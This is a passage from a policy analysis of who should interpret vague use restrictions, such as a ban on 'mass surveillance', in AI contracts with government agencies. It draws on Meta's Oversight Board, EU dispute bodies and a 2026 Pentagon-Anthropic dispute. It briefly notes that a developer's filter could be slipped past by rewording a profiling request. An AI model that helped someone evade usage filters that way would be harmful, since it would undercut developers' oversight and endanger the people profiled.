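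In-house restraint also depends on whose advice the leaders seek. In 1985 State Department experts had already prepared studies supporting the strict reading of the ABM Treaty, but officials left them out of the decision. William Sims, the lawyer who compiled the negotiating record for Sofaer, thought the record strongly supported that reading. An agency that can choose which lawyer to ask can often get the answer it wants without anyone acting dishonestly.

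### What would show how common loose readings are

These examples can't show how often parties stretch their own limits. Section 215 became famous because the government read it so loosely and somebody leaked that reading. If an agency lawyer tells an analyst that a search would break the rules, and the analyst drops the idea, there is usually nothing to leak. Developers' refusals are also hard to count, because neither the company nor the customer may want to publicise them. The known cases do show that officials can stretch a word's meaning very far and keep using that reading for years, especially in secret.

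A complete register of legal advice would be much better evidence. It would record each question about whether a restriction allowed a project, the lawyer's answer, and whether the project had already started. It would have to include refusals and projects that staff abandoned after an informal warning. A developer could keep a matching register of requests for exceptions, with the value of each customer's account. If large customers got exceptions far more often than small ones with similar requests, revenue would probably be influencing how the developer interpreted its restrictions.

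Even a full register wouldn't show which answers were wrong. To check them, outside lawyers with clearances could decide for themselves whether the restriction allowed 100 borderline projects from the register, without knowing who had asked or what the agency had decided. If they allowed 60 and the agency's lawyers had allowed 95, the agency was almost certainly reading its own limits loosely. The same test would work on a developer, which might be too lenient with its largest customers or too strict with unpopular ones.

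Negotiating records may help less than expected. A senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that Nunn and Sofaer had each found support in the secret ABM record, and that using it had "resolved nothing". The record was mostly American cables and notes, which the Soviets had never agreed to. After that experience, the Senate demanded the entire negotiating record of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes as a massive compilation. The parties to an AI contract could avoid needing such a record by signing a page of worked examples, such as whether analysing purchased location records counts as surveillance.

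## Whether outside review changes decisions and is obeyed

Facebook's rules used to forbid "praise" of dangerous organisations. Meta, its owner, applied the ban to a post reporting a Taliban spokesman's statement that girls' schools would reopen. In 2022 outside reviewers overturned the decision, reasoning that people may report what a group is doing without praising it. Like "mass surveillance", "praise" was a short term in a company's rules that somebody had to interpret.

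Those reviewers belonged to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to check its decisions about posts. Users in the European Union can also take a dispute with a platform to one of several independent bodies. Content moderation has produced more cases than any other field in which outsiders review a company's reading of its own vague rules.

### How the Oversight Board works

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. The Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, explains that Meta can't withdraw money it has already committed if it dislikes a decision. Meta could still stop adding money. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* reported in May 2026 that Meta had extended the funding by another year, for an undisclosed amount.

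Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then picked the other early members with the company. The Board now selects new members itself, and the trustees formally appoint them for fixed terms. The Board had 21 members at the time of the five-year review.

Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board chooses which cases to hear. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals.

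Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decision about a particular post unless doing so could break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject them. For example, the Board can order Meta to restore one report about the Taliban, but it can only advise Meta on how to define "praise" in every other post.

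### What Meta has done with the rulings

The Oversight Board says Meta has kept its promise to obey rulings on individual posts. The Board had made more than 200 of these rulings by July 2026, when two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommended the model to AI developers in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. But Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post. An intelligence agency that obeyed a ruling against its analysis of two million phones would lose something it badly wanted, so Meta's record is weak evidence that the agency would comply.

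The Oversight Board's 2024 report gives no total for decisions overturned, but 31 of that year's 65 decisions were "summary" decisions. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines these as cases in which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected them, so in nearly half the cases Meta abandoned its original decision before the Board ruled. A developer or an agency might also look harder at a doubtful reading if it knew a panel would examine it.

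Meta's record on recommendations is harder to judge. The Board had made 317 by August 2025, and its annual report groups them by what Meta had done:

| What Meta had done by August 2025 | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Carried them out, as published information showed | 60 |
| Partly carried them out, as published information showed | 47 |
| Reported progress | 89 |
| Reported that it had done the work or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 |
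| Declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Omitted or reframed them | 26 |

The Board's headline figure of 74% includes work in progress and work without published proof. Published information confirms that Meta had fully or partly carried out about a third of the recommendations. The five-year review nevertheless states that Meta "has implemented 75%". According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta gives the status of 89 of them in the second half of that year, and only 21 were complete.

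Even after a company carries out a recommendation, much may remain to be done. In June 2025 Meta reported that it had built the framework the Oversight Board wanted for judging Meta's work during elections. In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still hadn't established public measures of how well its enforcement worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

Some recommendations have changed how Meta interprets a word. Meta used to treat the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", as praise when it referred to people Meta had designated as dangerous, and it removed posts that used the word this way. It removed more posts because of "shaheed" than because of any other word. The Board pointed out that the word has several meanings, not all of them praise. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. This is only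 a before-and-after comparison, and wars during that period gave people other reasons to write about martyrs, but it suggests that correcting one interpretation can affect many cases.

Meta can also change the rules. In January 2025 it loosened several of its speech policies, and the Board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board could judge how Meta applied the new rules but couldn't restore the old ones. A panel interpreting a signed AI contract would be in a stronger position, because neither party could rewrite the text alone.

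### The Trump suspension

On 6 January 2021, while rioters were attacking the US Capitol, President Trump posted messages on Facebook praising them. The company removed two of his posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the suspension indefinitely, and later asked the Board whether that had been right. Facebook's rules provided for fixed-length suspensions and permanent bans, but not indefinite suspensions.

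In May 2021 the Board agreed that Trump had broken the rules and that Facebook had been justified in suspending him, but it refused to decide how long the suspension should last. It wrote that by imposing a "vague, standardless penalty" and then referring the case to the Board, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities". The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules and to justify it. The Board depends on Facebook for its facts, and the company had declined to answer several of its questions.

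Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, counted from January, and published a set of penalties for public figures who break its rules during unrest. In 2022 it adopted a policy for handling crises, which the Board had also recommended. The Board's refusal to fill the gap in Facebook's rules therefore led the company to write clearer ones itself, and Trump stayed off Facebook in the meantime.

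A panel might face the same choice if an AI contract banned "mass surveillance" without defining it. Sending the question back works when one company wrote the rules and can amend them alone. But a developer and an agency that had argued over the definition for months would probably deadlock again, so their contract should give the panel the power to fill gaps, as a court can.

### Dispute bodies under Article 21

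The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. Under its Article 21, a national regulator can certify a body to settle disputes between platforms and users if the body is independent, has the right expertise and doesn't pay its staff according to who wins. The platform pays the body's fees, while users pay little or nothing. Platforms must engage in good faith, but they don't have to follow the body's decision, and either side can still go to court.

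In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified bodies in eight countries. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's success. The fees may also tempt a body to favour users, because users choose where to complain and a body that often agrees with them may attract more cases, which the platforms pay for.

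Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Dublin and started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, handles disputes about several large platforms. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Where the Centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

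These percentages leave out most of the Centre's decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed material within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, has the latest full breakdown:

| Decision | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the user by default, because the platform sent no material | 7,378 | 72% |
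| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre sided with users in 88% of its decisions, but it usually decided without seeing the disputed material. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but platforms supplied enough material for the Centre to review fewer than 150 of these cases. It overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. In the year to September 2026, Google sent two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested.

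User Rights has had similar trouble. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. But in disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to provide the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, nearly always in the user's favour. In cases where it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

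Compliance varies widely between platforms. User Rights measures how often a platform's final treatment of content matches the body's own view, including cases where the body agreed with the platform from the start. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms, including TikTok, more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil-society groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. It doesn't receive consistent data on compliance, so the true number may be higher.

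Meta obeys the Oversight Board's rulings on posts but mostly disregards those from User Rights. One reason is that it promised in advance to obey the Board. Meta may also see a default decision from User Rights as a penalty for missing paperwork rather than as evidence that it misread its rules. Together, these explanations suggest that an AI contract should make a panel's rulings binding and require the customer to give the panel what it needs to reach a proper decision.

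### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 2% of them wrongly. One in 20 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complains to an outside body, but only one in 2,000 of the other users does. The body receives 1,000 justified complaints and 490 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 67% of the decisions it reviewed, even though the platform was right 98% of the time.

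Real complaints are just as unrepresentative. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested through internal appeals. The 74% at Appeals Centre Europe comes from a different group of complaints, and neither figure covers the far larger number of decisions that nobody contested.

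The Centre's average also depends heavily on who complains and about what. Nearly half of the cases it reviewed in the year to March 2026 concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and it overturned 70% of those decisions. It overturned only 31% of decisions on posts reported as misinformation. The three civil-society groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, so a few active organisations can shift the overall rate considerably. The Oversight Board's caseload is even less typical, because its members choose the cases.

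An overturned decision also shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the company. Careful people can differ over whether a cartoon is hateful, and the reviewer isn't always right. The figures show that platforms often make decisions an outside reviewer would reject, but not how often an intelligence agency or an AI developer would misread a use restriction.

### What would carry over to AI contracts

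Published reasons would help AI customers at least as much as social media users. The Board's pressure for clearer explanations is also worth copying. Since 2024, partly because of the Board's recommendations, Meta has told users which policy it thinks they broke. A developer that suspends a customer could tell them which use it objects to and how it reads the relevant term.

Complaints, however, are a poor way to discover forbidden surveillance. A user notices when a post disappears, and anyone who sees a hateful post can report it, but people in a location database don't know they have anything to report. A panel that waited for complaints would hear many cases in which the developer had read a restriction too strictly and hardly any in which the customer had read one too loosely. This imbalance might gradually lead it to narrow the ban.

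The parties could correct this by having an auditor send the panel a random sample of uses from the customer's logs, including uses nobody had questioned, with the records needed to judge them. The sample would also produce something close to a real error rate, which neither the Board nor the Article 21 bodies can offer.

### Appeals at AI companies

AI developers offer suspended customers some kind of appeal. OpenAI's terms of use have let people appeal to its support team if they think it suspended their account by mistake, and Anthropic has provided an online appeal form for disabled accounts. These reviews are internal, so the company that interpreted the rule also decides whether its interpretation was right. Large customers may negotiate better procedures, but those contracts are mostly private. Article 21 probably wouldn't help a business that lost access to a model, because it covers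 platforms that spread users' content to the public.

The closest precedent for outside review of a suspension came in 2026, when Meta's Oversight Board examined an account ban for the first time. Meta had permanently disabled the account of a user who had threatened a journalist. The Board thought the ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). A wrongful suspension could do much more damage to a hospital or government agency that had built its work around an AI model than to a social media user.

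Several Board members want AI companies to set up similar bodies. Yoshino and Lemos propose that these be independent, with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published decisions, some of which would bind the company. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's criticism that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism. They are recommending their own institution's model, and the Board admits that no other social media company has copied it.

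Their proposal would also bind only the developer. Such a body could order Anthropic to restore a customer it had suspended after reading "surveillance" too broadly, but it couldn't order the Pentagon to stop a project that Anthropic's policy forbade unless the Pentagon had also agreed to obey its rulings.

Another proposal, excerpted by The Living Library, would have AI developers build internal courts to decide how their models should interpret ambiguous rules. Each ruling would guide later ones, creating a kind of common law. This could make a developer's initial interpretations more consistent, and customers could plan around the rulings if the developer published them. But in a contract dispute, the court would belong to one of the parties, so the customer would have little reason to accept its decision as final.

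## Whether a ruling can come in time and what it can undo

The timing of a ruling on surveillance can matter as much as its content, because an agency can't fully undo the wrongful profiling of thousands of protesters. Meta, by contrast, can restore a wrongly removed post months later.

### One request under five arrangements

Suppose a defence analyst suspects that a foreign government is steering a protest movement. Her agency has bought location records for phones near several demonstrations. She asks an AI system to link the records with social-media posts, identify the protest organisers and list their foreign contacts. Many of the people in the data live in the United States. The contract forbids "mass surveillance of Americans" but doesn't define the term.

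The agency can argue that it is looking for foreigners, that it bought the records legally, and that analysis isn't surveillance. The developer can reply that the analyst can't find the foreign contacts without first identifying thousands of Americans whom nobody suspects of anything. In this example, the system would take an afternoon to produce a first list.

If the developer has the final word, how quickly it can rule depends largely on where the model runs. On a system like Claude Gov, the analyst first decides for herself what the restriction means, unless the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. The developer can't see her prompt and may never hear about the project. If the model runs on the developer's own cloud, a filter could stop the request in seconds, and cleared staff could settle the question within days. But the filter could miss the request. Microsoft acted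 against the Israeli military unit only after a newspaper report, and then took seven weeks to cut it off.

If the customer decides, an agency lawyer can answer the same afternoon. The agency is also best placed to undo a mistake, because it holds the list and knows who received copies. But nobody outside the agency is likely to learn of the request, so a wrong answer could stand for years.

A court can act only after the developer has discovered the disputed use and complained. Under an ordinary procurement contract, the developer must first send a claim to the agency's contracting officer. It normally has to keep providing the service in the meantime, so the analyst can continue the disputed use. Tillipman expects these disputes to end months or years after that use, usually with a payment. Even urgent cases take much longer than the analyst's work, which may take only an afternoon. Anthropic's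 lawsuits took 171 days to reach judgment in California and 200 days in the D.C. Circuit.

Under the model clause for a neutral panel, either side could ask the panel about the project before the analyst starts. She would then wait for a ruling, due under a 28-day timetable borrowed from British building disputes, unless a senior official certified that waiting would endanger lives. But the panel rules only when someone asks, so it would never hear of the project if the agency's lawyers saw no problem and the developer didn't know about it.

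No American regulator has the job of approving such requests. Congress could create one and adopt a rule like the EU's for live face recognition by police, which requires advance approval except in emergencies. An outsider would then normally interpret the restriction before the analyst had a list, whether or not anyone had complained. The agency would still decide whether its project needed approval.

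| Who has the final word | First reading | Who else learns of the request | When a final reading could come | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, with the model on the agency's system | The analyst, unless the model refuses | Probably nobody at the developer | Days or weeks after a leak, or never | Ending the contract, or training the next model to refuse |
| Developer, with the model on its own cloud | The developer, through its filter | The developer's cleared staff, if the filter flags the request | Within days | Blocking the request or suspending the account |
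| Customer | The analyst or an agency lawyer | Her supervisors, and perhaps an inspector general | The same day | The agency stops and deletes the list, if it chooses to |
| Court | The agency | The developer, if somebody tells it | The contracting officer has 60 days for a smaller claim. The developer then has 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue, and a judgment may take another year or more | Usually money or a statement of what the contract means |
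| Neutral body | The agency, which must wait if the use is in dispute | The panel, and the developer in outline | 28 days, or 42 in a complex case; a court may revise it | A binding order not to start, or to stop |
| Regulator with prior approval | The agency, when it decides whether to apply | The regulator | Before the use, or soon after an emergency start; a court may revise it | Refusal, or an order to stop and delete the results |

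The court row covers disputes with a government customer. A developer that sued a private company could ask a judge for a temporary order within days, but the boards and the special court that hear federal contract claims generally can't order an agency to stop what it is doing.

### The rule while a dispute is pending

In most of these arrangements, the analyst could finish her list before anyone gave a final reading. Whether she may keep working during the dispute therefore matters more to the people in the data than who eventually wins. If she may, a ruling against the agency a year later protects only the people it hasn't profiled yet. If she must wait, a foreign plot could succeed before the agency gets a ruling in its favour.

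Anthropic's litigation illustrates how much an interim decision can settle. On 11 March 2026 the company asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its exclusion from defence work until the court had ruled on whether the exclusion was legal. The court refused on 8 April. It called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and expressly left them for later, deciding only that suspending the exclusion would do more harm than leaving it in place. It also left open the government's argument that the court had no power to suspend the exclusion.

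The Department went on replacing Claude while the case continued. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. If Anthropic had won when the judgment came 15 days later, it would have had little classified work left to keep. The same would be true if it won the rehearing it has requested. The April decision wasn't the only reason the work moved, since the Department was always free to choose another supplier, but it also let the Department keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

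In California, Anthropic got its interim order in 17 days. The order let military contractors keep dealing with the company in their other business, which Hegseth had tried to forbid. By August the government had obeyed the order for more than five months, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the government had shown no harm from doing so. This is only weak evidence that the order was harmless, because the other exclusion stayed in force throughout and gave the Department most of what it wanted.

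### When to pause a disputed use

Two kinds of error are possible while a dispute is pending. The interim rule may let a forbidden use through, or it may block a permitted one. American courts face the same problem whenever someone asks for a temporary injunction. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, dealt with a supplier that had ended a distributor's contract. The distributor sued and wanted the supplier to keep to the contract until the case was over. Posner's approach was to compare the cost of each possible mistake, multiplied by the chance of making it. Adapted to a use restriction, his formula is:

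Pause the use if *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the contract forbids the use, *H* is the harm if the use continues and turns out to be forbidden, and *B* is the loss if the use stops and turns out to be permitted. Both *H* and *B* include only effects that occur before the final ruling and that the ruling can't repair. Rearranging the formula shows that the use should pause if *p* is greater than *B* / (*H* + *B*).

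The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. The missile case is Michael's hypothetical, in which the two sides disagree about whether a ban on autonomous weapons covers an automatic interceptor. The chance that the use is forbidden is the same in both columns, so the results differ only because of the stakes.

| | Protest request, with a ruling in six weeks | Missile defence, with an attack under way |
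| --- | --- | --- |
| *p*, the chance that the use is forbidden | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *H*, the harm if a forbidden use continues | 50 (thousands of people profiled) | 100 (the system might hit an airliner) |
| *B*, the loss if a permitted use stops | 10 (a lead goes cold) | 10,000 (the missile hits a city) |
| *p* × *H* | 20 | 40 |
| (1 − *p*) × *B* | 6 | 6,000 |
| Pause if *p* is above | 17% | 99% |
| Interim rule | Wait for the ruling | Fire, and review the decision afterwards |

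The analyst should wait even though the agency is more likely than not to be right, but the officer should fire unless he is practically certain that the contract forbids it. A single interim rule for every disputed use will therefore produce a very bad result in one of these cases, because the analyst finishes her list if all disputed uses continue and the missile lands if they all stop. The contract could instead make waiting the rule for surveillance and acting the rule for defence against an attack under way.

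The formula depends on estimates, and the agency knows much more than anyone else about *B* and has a reason to exaggerate it. In this example, the agency would have to more than triple its estimate, from 10 to over 33, to change the result. That leaves some room for honest error, but an official can always exceed 33 by claiming that a delay would be a disaster. Requiring the official to sign the estimate, and having an auditor later compare it with what happened, would discourage the worst exaggerations.

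A court normally starts with the harm to the party asking for the injunction. The developer loses almost nothing if the analyst carries on, so *H* would be close to zero and she would nearly always be free to continue. Judges also consider the public interest, but when the government is the opposing party they treat its interest and the public's as one question, as the D.C. Circuit did in April. The people in the phone records are part of the public too, and nobody in the case would represent them. A contract could avoid this by having the panel or judge count harm to people outside the contract.

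The length of the wait also matters. Suppose a ruling would take 18 months instead of six weeks, and the agency's loss grows in proportion, from 10 to 130. If most of the harm to the protesters happens when the analyst first identifies them, *H* stays near 50. The expected loss is now 78 from pausing and 20 from continuing, so the test favours letting her continue. (If she added new phones every week, *H* would grow too and the answer might change back.) A tribunal this slow may therefore be unable to justify a pause that a six-week panel could, and without the pause its ruling would come too late to prevent most of the harm.

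A partial pause can be better than pausing everything or nothing. The analyst might examine the contacts of foreign accounts the agency already suspects, without using the location records. The agency would keep much of the benefit, and most of the protesters would stay anonymous. If the work can't wait, the system could produce the list and the agency could seal it, so that nobody reads it unless the ruling allows it.

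### What each remedy can undo

Damages are suited to disputes in which someone has lost money. Here the developer has been paid and the protesters aren't parties to the contract. The developer and the agency could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, but American courts won't enforce a sum that is really a penalty. Because the developer would lose almost nothing from a breach, any sum large enough to deter the agency would look like a penalty. Even a party that has plainly lost money may not be able to recover it from the government. In April the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's lost business as irreparable because the company had no way to recover it if it won.

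An order to stop is more useful, because it prevents the next batch of profiles. It can also require the agency to delete the list, recall copies and drop any investigation that began with it. It can't make people forget what they read. The order also depends on someone checking that the agency has complied. If the system is classified, that person must be an auditor with a security clearance.

Technical blocking is the only one of these remedies that works before the harm occurs. But a filter applies the developer's reading immediately, with no chance for the agency to argue its side, so it wrongly blocks some requests and wrongly allows others. It might stop an analyst who is studying foreign propaganda about the protests, but allow the original request if she calls the organisers "network nodes".

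For a military customer, the second kind of error can be very serious. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That is a good reason not to automatically block uses in missile defence, but a weaker reason not to block a request to profile protesters, since the agency could wait a few days for a review.

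Blocking also has to be adjustable to carry out a ruling. On its own cloud, a developer can change a filter soon after a panel decides that "surveillance" covers bought records. On a system like Claude Gov, the change would have to wait until the Department installed a new model.

### The limits of termination

Ending the contract removes the whole system to deal with one use. The analyst can no longer use it for her protest project, but neither can anyone else in the agency use it for work that nobody disputed. Tillipman adds that by the time a developer ends the contract, the use it objected to has already happened.

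The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long termination takes when the customer wants it. On 27 February the President and Hegseth allowed six months for the change. A memorandum of 5 March gave every part of the Department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Some civilian agencies were much faster. The California court found that the government's personnel office blocked Claude on the first day and that the Treasury removed it within about a week.

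The military took much longer to stop using Claude. Ma reported in March that its forces were still using Claude to help identify potential targets in the war with Iran. In September Michael said that Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had moved to other models months earlier, but that other classified work hadn't. The military's use of Claude ended only in early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué! complained in the headline of *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) that nobody had explained the delay. Even with a presidential order and several suppliers eager to take over, the military needed just over seven months.

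If a developer had ended the contract over a forbidden project, the customer would have had no reason to stop using the model quickly, and might not have stopped at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. In official statements on 27 February, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services during the phase-out, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. Since Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude already on the Department's systems, a termination letter alone wouldn't have stopped the analyst.

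Some evidence suggests that the dependence was less serious than it looked. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. Michael told reporters that the change had "been great" and that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had an interest in saying so, because Michael had pushed for the break and Palantir sells the platform. They were also describing the situation after months of preparation, so their accounts don't show what a sudden withdrawal in March would have done in the middle of a war.

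The Department now uses several companies' models, which makes it much safer for one developer to withdraw. It also lets the analyst send the same request to another model the next morning.
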